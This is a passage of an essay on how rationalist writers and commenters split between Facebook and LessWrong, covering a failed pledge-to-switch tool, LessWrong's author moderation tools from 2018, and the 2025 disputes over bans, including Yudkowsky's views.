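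This was a good prediction for everyday conversation. After Mowshowitz had written again about social media, Griffes (2019) posted *Should EA collectively leave Facebook?* on the EA Forum. The only full answer was no. Griffes advised people who stayed to install a program that blocks the news feed, which deals with Mowshowitz's main complaint without anybody having to move. The prediction was less accurate for essays, many of which moved to a public site once LessWrong had recovered.

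### A pledge to leave together

Mowshowitz had asked people to leave Facebook one at a time, which is hard on whoever goes first. Some rationalists put up money for a tool that would let people pledge to switch to another site once enough others had pledged to do the same.

Suppose 101 friends use Facebook, and each gets one unit of benefit from every friend on the same site. They could all move to a new site where each friend is worth two units. The first person to move would give up 100 units and get none, so nobody moves. If 34 others had already moved, the next person would get 68 units there and 66 on Facebook, and should move. A pledge that takes effect once 35 people sign would therefore move enough people at once that the rest would gain by following. But the pledge only helps if the new site is better. If each friend there were worth 0.8 units, everyone would be worse off even if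 all 101 moved, so nobody should sign.

The tool failed. A 2018 LessWrong post blamed the way its backers had spent the money, which paid for building a basic version but not for polishing or advertising it. The writer thought better planning would have prevented this, and took the community's willingness to let the project drop as a sign that something was seriously wrong with its members. One commenter thought coordination wasn't the real obstacle, and that big projects succeed when one person or a small group has a vision and attracts others to it, as had happened with both the original LessWrong and its relaunch.

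Other commenters argued about whether there was anything better to switch to. One thought Facebook must be good enough, since people abandon even well-established products when something sufficiently better comes along. Another replied that it was bad even at organising events. Its search listed events in no clear order, a page for a recurring event didn't show whether it was the latest one, and Facebook limited how many people an organiser could invite. This commenter cited *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky's 2017 book about how groups get stuck in situations that no member can improve alone.

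Said Achmiz, the LessWrong commenter who had criticised Yudkowsky's move to Facebook, objected that "good enough" could just mean that people hadn't left yet, which everyone already knew. People could stay on Facebook without thinking about it, but to leave they had to find an alternative and learn to use it. He was right that their staying was weak evidence of Facebook's quality. But another participant had looked at open-source imitations of Facebook and found them quite bad, and expected that Google Plus would have ended up treating its users no better. On that view, the alternatives were like the site worth 0.8 units per friend, and better advertising wouldn't have saved the tool.

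Achmiz thought it was a mistake to look for a single replacement. He compared Facebook to a Swiss army knife that somebody was using to chop vegetables, saw wood and trim their nails, and said that person should get a kitchen knife, a saw and nail clippers. Mowshowitz had similarly recommended a separate medium for each purpose. The participant who had looked at the alternatives answered that Facebook's functions depended on one another. The same list of friends served for messages, invitations and posts, and people could choose which of them to pay attention to. This participant wanted a replacement that would let them "spam almost exactly the right people".

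### Whether Yudkowsky needed to keep his essays on Facebook

Achmiz's main example was Yudkowsky. Achmiz accepted that Yudkowsky might want to reach people on Facebook, but said he could do that by publishing his essays on a blog and sharing each one on his wall, instead of keeping the only copy on Facebook. If Yudkowsky didn't have time to set up a blog, Achmiz said, plenty of people would do it for free, including Achmiz himself.

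The participant who defended Facebook replied that its users don't click through to links. This participant usually read only what people quoted in the post itself, and thought others did the same. Commenting on a blog required another account, and even people who signed up couldn't expect many Facebook users to see their comments. When rationalist bloggers shared an essay on Facebook, most of the serious discussion happened there rather than on the blog.

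Achmiz had an answer to each of these points:

| Objection to a blog | Achmiz's answer |
|---|---|
| Facebook users won't follow a link | Paste the full text into the Facebook post |
| Commenters would need a new account | Let them log in to the blog with their Facebook accounts |
| Yudkowsky wants to block people | Block their Facebook logins on the blog |
| The discussion happens on Facebook | Leave it there, or copy the comments to the blog |
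| A blog looks too formal | Choose a more casual design |

The last and least technical objection concerned Facebook's appearance. Its text and writing box are small and the page is cluttered, so a post doesn't look like the most important thing on the screen. The participant took this as a signal that nobody would judge a post as serious work, and wrote things there that they wouldn't have written elsewhere. Achmiz suspected that people had made up this explanation afterwards, and doubted that it would survive a proper test. But *On Social Spaces* had independently described the same effect, so it was probably real for some people, though neither account established how common it was.

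Achmiz was largely right about the essays. In 2018 Yudkowsky put the full text of three Facebook posts on LessWrong, which made them easy to find and link to without losing him his Facebook readers. The plan would have worked less well for comments. Copying them to a blog became much harder that year, when Facebook restricted its API, and leaving them on Facebook would have preserved the essays without the replies.

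Achmiz overstated his case in believing that the only real drawback of a blog was the effort of considering one, and that Yudkowsky hadn't made that effort. Yudkowsky already had a personal site and a Tumblr, as well as his old accounts on LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, so he knew what they offered. With a blog, he would also have had to watch a second set of comments or explain why there weren't any. He had left LessWrong partly to avoid tiresome arguments, so that could have been reason enough not to start one.

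### LessWrong gives its writers a delete button

LessWrong's new team tried to address the reasons writers stayed away. In *Models of moderation*, Oliver Habryka reported that several of the best authors preferred not to publish there because they expected aggressive and needlessly critical comments. He wanted people to feel safe enough to stop treating a discussion as a fight. He thought too little moderation would leave them afraid of each other and too much would make them afraid of the moderators.

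Habryka considered letting authors moderate their own posts, restrict who could comment, or run separate sections of the site. He thought only trusted users should have these powers, because commenters would otherwise worry about putting work into comments that an author might delete. One reader suggested that authors could simply write "please be gentle" or "fight me" at the bottom of a post. The reader valued LessWrong's needlessly critical comments and much preferred them to silence.

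From 18 February 2018, authors with enough karma could delete comments on their posts, with or without leaving a trace, and ban people from commenting on one post or all of them. They first had to choose one of three moderation styles, to show commenters what to expect. The strictest, "Reign of Terror", meant the author would delete anything they judged counterproductive. Authors needed more karma to moderate posts that the site had promoted to its front page.

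One user noticed that Yudkowsky had enough karma to use the strongest powers on his promoted posts, and that most other front-page writers apparently did not. The user thought the team had probably made the right decision, because Yudkowsky's writing was popular, but told them not to present it as a matter of principle.

In the comments on *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, Habryka wrote that he had wanted authors to control their personal pages before he discussed the new site with Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky hadn't asked for authors to control front-page posts, but the team couldn't promote an author's best work there without either extending that control to the front page or taking it away from the author. Yudkowsky had asked for a way to delete comments without a trace, which Habryka also wanted for spam. The user whom LessWrong had banned for mass-downvoting in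 2014 had since left more than 100 comments on one writer's post, and a placeholder for each deleted comment would have filled the page.

Achmiz thought invisible deletion was likely to end in disaster, and asked for at least a public log of what moderators and authors had done. Habryka liked the idea and compared it to keeping accounts, which most people never read but can check if they suspect something is wrong. LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, an index of posts on the subject, shows that the team announced the log that June. This was an improvement on Facebook, which had no such log.

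### Islands that everyone can see

A week after the tools appeared, Raemon, who worked on the site, explained the larger plan behind them in *Meta-tations on Moderation* (2018). Raemon thought rationalists had made a lot of progress in the previous five years, including on AI alignment, but that much of it was in private blogs, Facebook threads, Tumblr posts, Google documents and unrecorded conversations. Some participants on Facebook had also blocked each other, so it was hard to tell what people had said and who had been able to read it.

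The plan took its name from a thought experiment by Scott Alexander. Several factions are fighting over how to run a country when somebody discovers an archipelago of empty islands. Each faction settles an island and lives by its own rules. Ten people with their own island can try something too strange to win a majority in a group of a hundred, and then tell the others how it went.

On LessWrong, each author's page would have its own norms for discussion. One author might welcome any objection, while another might expect commenters to know the basics and help develop an idea before attacking it. Raemon wanted these conversations to be public even if commenting had to be restricted, so that anyone could read them, learn from them and reply elsewhere.

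Raemon admitted that letting authors delete comments would discourage some critics, but he thought writers would also stay silent or move somewhere private if they couldn't have the conversation they wanted. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who had published GiveWell's reasoning for nearly a decade and could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had changed his mind. Karnofsky's best criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely. This is some evidence that losing most strangers does a discussion little harm, but it comes from one organisation, and newcomers can't become well informed unless they can read the discussion.

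One reader gave an example of what might be lost if authors controlled the comments on their posts. The most valuable thing this reader had ever read about meditation was a comment that summarised a research paper and was critical of meditation. The commenter had never published a post. If the discussion's author had asked for no basic criticism, the commenter could have published the comment separately, but probably wouldn't have bothered. Mowshowitz thought people feared deletion more than they needed to. He could delete anything on his own blog, but had only ever removed duplicates and comments with typing errors, and even that made him feel slightly bad.

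Another participant questioned the value of public discussion. Explaining something to one person takes up the explainer's time as well as the listener's, which doubles the total time, but a conversation can be fitted to the listener and might therefore take half as long as reading an essay. Explaining an idea separately to 50 people for ten minutes each would take 1,000 minutes, counting both people's time. Having each of them read a 20-minute essay would also take 1,000 minutes, plus the time spent writing it.

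Mowshowitz pointed out that the explainer's time is usually worth more than the listeners'. In the example, the explainer spends 500 minutes talking and has to start again when the 51st person asks. Someone else added that when a reader finds a mistake in a public discussion, everybody following it sees the correction. To correct a mistake after 50 private conversations, the explainer would have to track down all 50 people, which hardly anyone would do.

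Few of the planned islands, where authors would set their own rules, ever took shape. One reader found it much harder to remember separate rules for each author than for each section of Reddit. Another expected most authors to use their moderation powers only in emergencies, since few people have the energy to moderate a discussion as carefully as Alexander did on Slate Star Codex. In 2025 one of LessWrong's moderators confirmed that most authors didn't use the ban feature. Habryka had once considered the AI Alignment Forum a good example of the plan working, but by 2025 he thought its structure was a fairly big mistake, for mostly unrelated reasons.

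### How good the Facebook threads were

Raemon preferred LessWrong for publishing an idea because posts there were easier to link to and format. He would have preferred Facebook for discussing an idea if he hadn't been working on LessWrong. In the right sort of Facebook thread, people he respected would join and try to improve the idea. They shared enough assumptions to get past the basics, and were few enough that he could read everything they wrote. LessWrong's commenters often seemed to him to criticize details that didn't matter.

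He knew this could just mean he liked hearing from people who agreed with him. But he said his friends often disagreed with him, and usually did it better than strangers because they first tried to understand what he wanted to achieve. He didn't think the average Facebook commenter was especially good. The threads worked because one or two people from a small group he deeply respected would reliably join in.

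Another user thanked him for explaining why Facebook felt safer and more pleasant, and still planned to post there. Someone replied that a friend had recently given up on showing another person one of their Facebook posts because looking for it was so annoying. A member of LessWrong's team thought the community could have preserved its culture on Facebook but could never have formed it there. On Facebook, authors couldn't display their rules beside the comment box, and readers couldn't downvote bad comments.

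Achmiz, by contrast, had read rationalists' Facebook discussions on many subjects for several years and thought their rigour and quality of ideas were low. Some had made him think less of prominent people in the community. He thought it would be catastrophic if LessWrong became like that, and saw it as a bad sign that people enjoyed the threads more. Another user agreed that commenting on Facebook was too easy. Readers had to get past a dozen remarks like "Great idea!" to find the real conversation, and acquaintances would jump into advanced arguments with irrelevant points. This user thought LessWrong made commenting feel too hard, but considered that the better mistake.

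Achmiz later extended the argument to Yudkowsky's absence from LessWrong. He said the forum had lost the writer of the early essays because of the passage of time. If Yudkowsky had stayed through the following decade, Achmiz argued, he would presumably have posted the same things he posted on Facebook and attracted the same comments. Achmiz accepted that these posts and comments would have been easier to search, link to and preserve on LessWrong, but thought they would have lowered its average quality.

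This assumes that Yudkowsky would have written the same things wherever he was, which is hard to reconcile with Achmiz's belief that harsh criticism had made Yudkowsky's early writing much better. If it had, ten more years of criticism on LessWrong might have improved the later writing too. Achmiz could reply that Yudkowsky would have stayed on LessWrong only if it had become as comfortable as Facebook, and that the criticism would then have disappeared too.

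Neither side produced a sample of threads for others to judge, and they may have been reading different ones. Raemon was describing only the right sort of thread, among people he knew, and many of these threads were probably closed to outsiders. Someone who mostly read public threads would have seen more strangers and more shallow comments. Both descriptions could be accurate. If so, critics were least likely to have seen the discussion that Raemon most wanted to bring back.

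### Yudkowsky's return and the dispute of 2025

The new powers didn't bring Yudkowsky back in the way the team had hoped, and he drifted to Twitter instead. But in the end he did post on the forum again fairly often. The list of Yudkowsky's posts there gives these totals, leaving out a page that only holds his short notes:

| Year | Posts | Written with others |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 |
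| 2025 | 8 | 3 |
| 2026, to early May | 2 | 0 |

These posts were popular, and "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", from April 2026, has a score of 672. Several of them make the case about AI risk to a wide audience, so MIRI's 2024 decision to concentrate on warning the public probably explains the 2025 increase better than the delete button, which had already existed for seven years.

In the summer of 2025 the argument about that button started again in the comments under the 2018 announcement. An author had banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz had criticised one of them, and readers had voted his comment to the top of the page with a score of 39. His defenders thought readers needed to see this sort of criticism next to the original post. Achmiz argued that anyone who publishes on a public forum should also give their critics a platform, because the first thing he wants to know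 about a convincing idea is what other people think of it.

His opponents were more concerned about what it was like to talk with him. One moderator thought it was no great weakness to avoid people who seem to despise you. Another user proposed letting authors mute a critic and marking the critic's comments so that everyone else knew the author wouldn't see them. The moderator compared this to a group conversation in which one person ignores another while everyone else keeps talking to both. Habryka also feared that the marks would shame authors out of using the feature.

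The moderators set some limits on authors. One moderator considered what he would do if an author deleted good objections from three critics. He saw no need to act, because the three could publish their comments together and would probably get more votes than the original post. If there were only one critic, and that person left the site, he might remove the author's power to ban people and ask the critic to come back. Nobody at Facebook would have done this for someone Yudkowsky had blocked.

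On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site. According to LessWrong's index, the announcement drew 419 comments, and the user Zack M. Davis posted a reply about it on 30 May 2026 that takes about 50 minutes to read. During the earlier argument, Davis had agreed that authors' bans hid useful criticism, but he could tolerate them because they at least followed a clear rule. He was more worried about moderators punishing people for how their comments made others feel.

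A long-standing user who had also been banned by an author later compared author moderation to being judged by one's opponent in a debate. This user suspected that LessWrong's team had built it to please Yudkowsky and found other justifications afterwards, and asked him whether he still wanted it. Another user thought LessWrong had taken the moderation system of a blog host such as Substack, where each writer has a separate site, and put it on a forum where everyone's posts appear together. Anyone who started a discussion could then moderate an argument they were part of. The user added that blocking someone causes little trouble on Facebook and Twitter, where strangers come and go, but much more on a forum where the same few hundred people may have known each other for ten years.

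Yudkowsky confirmed that the moderation powers had not brought him back to LessWrong, although he had once hoped they would. He found even Twitter less unpleasant than LessWrong, where people put more effort into more complicated misinterpretations of him and other readers visibly upvoted them. He left those comments up because he didn't think the audience would sympathise if he deleted them, and because the people who wrote them perhaps believed they were doing their duty. This fits what happened in 2010, when deleting one post led to years of argument. He could have the same power on LessWrong as on his own Facebook wall without readers there accepting his use of it.

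Yudkowsky said that the last time he wanted to post something that belonged on LessWrong, he would have done it only if he could turn the comments off completely. Habryka thought that would be a bad idea for the forum. Yudkowsky's essays from April and May 2026 both have open comment sections, with 94 comments each.
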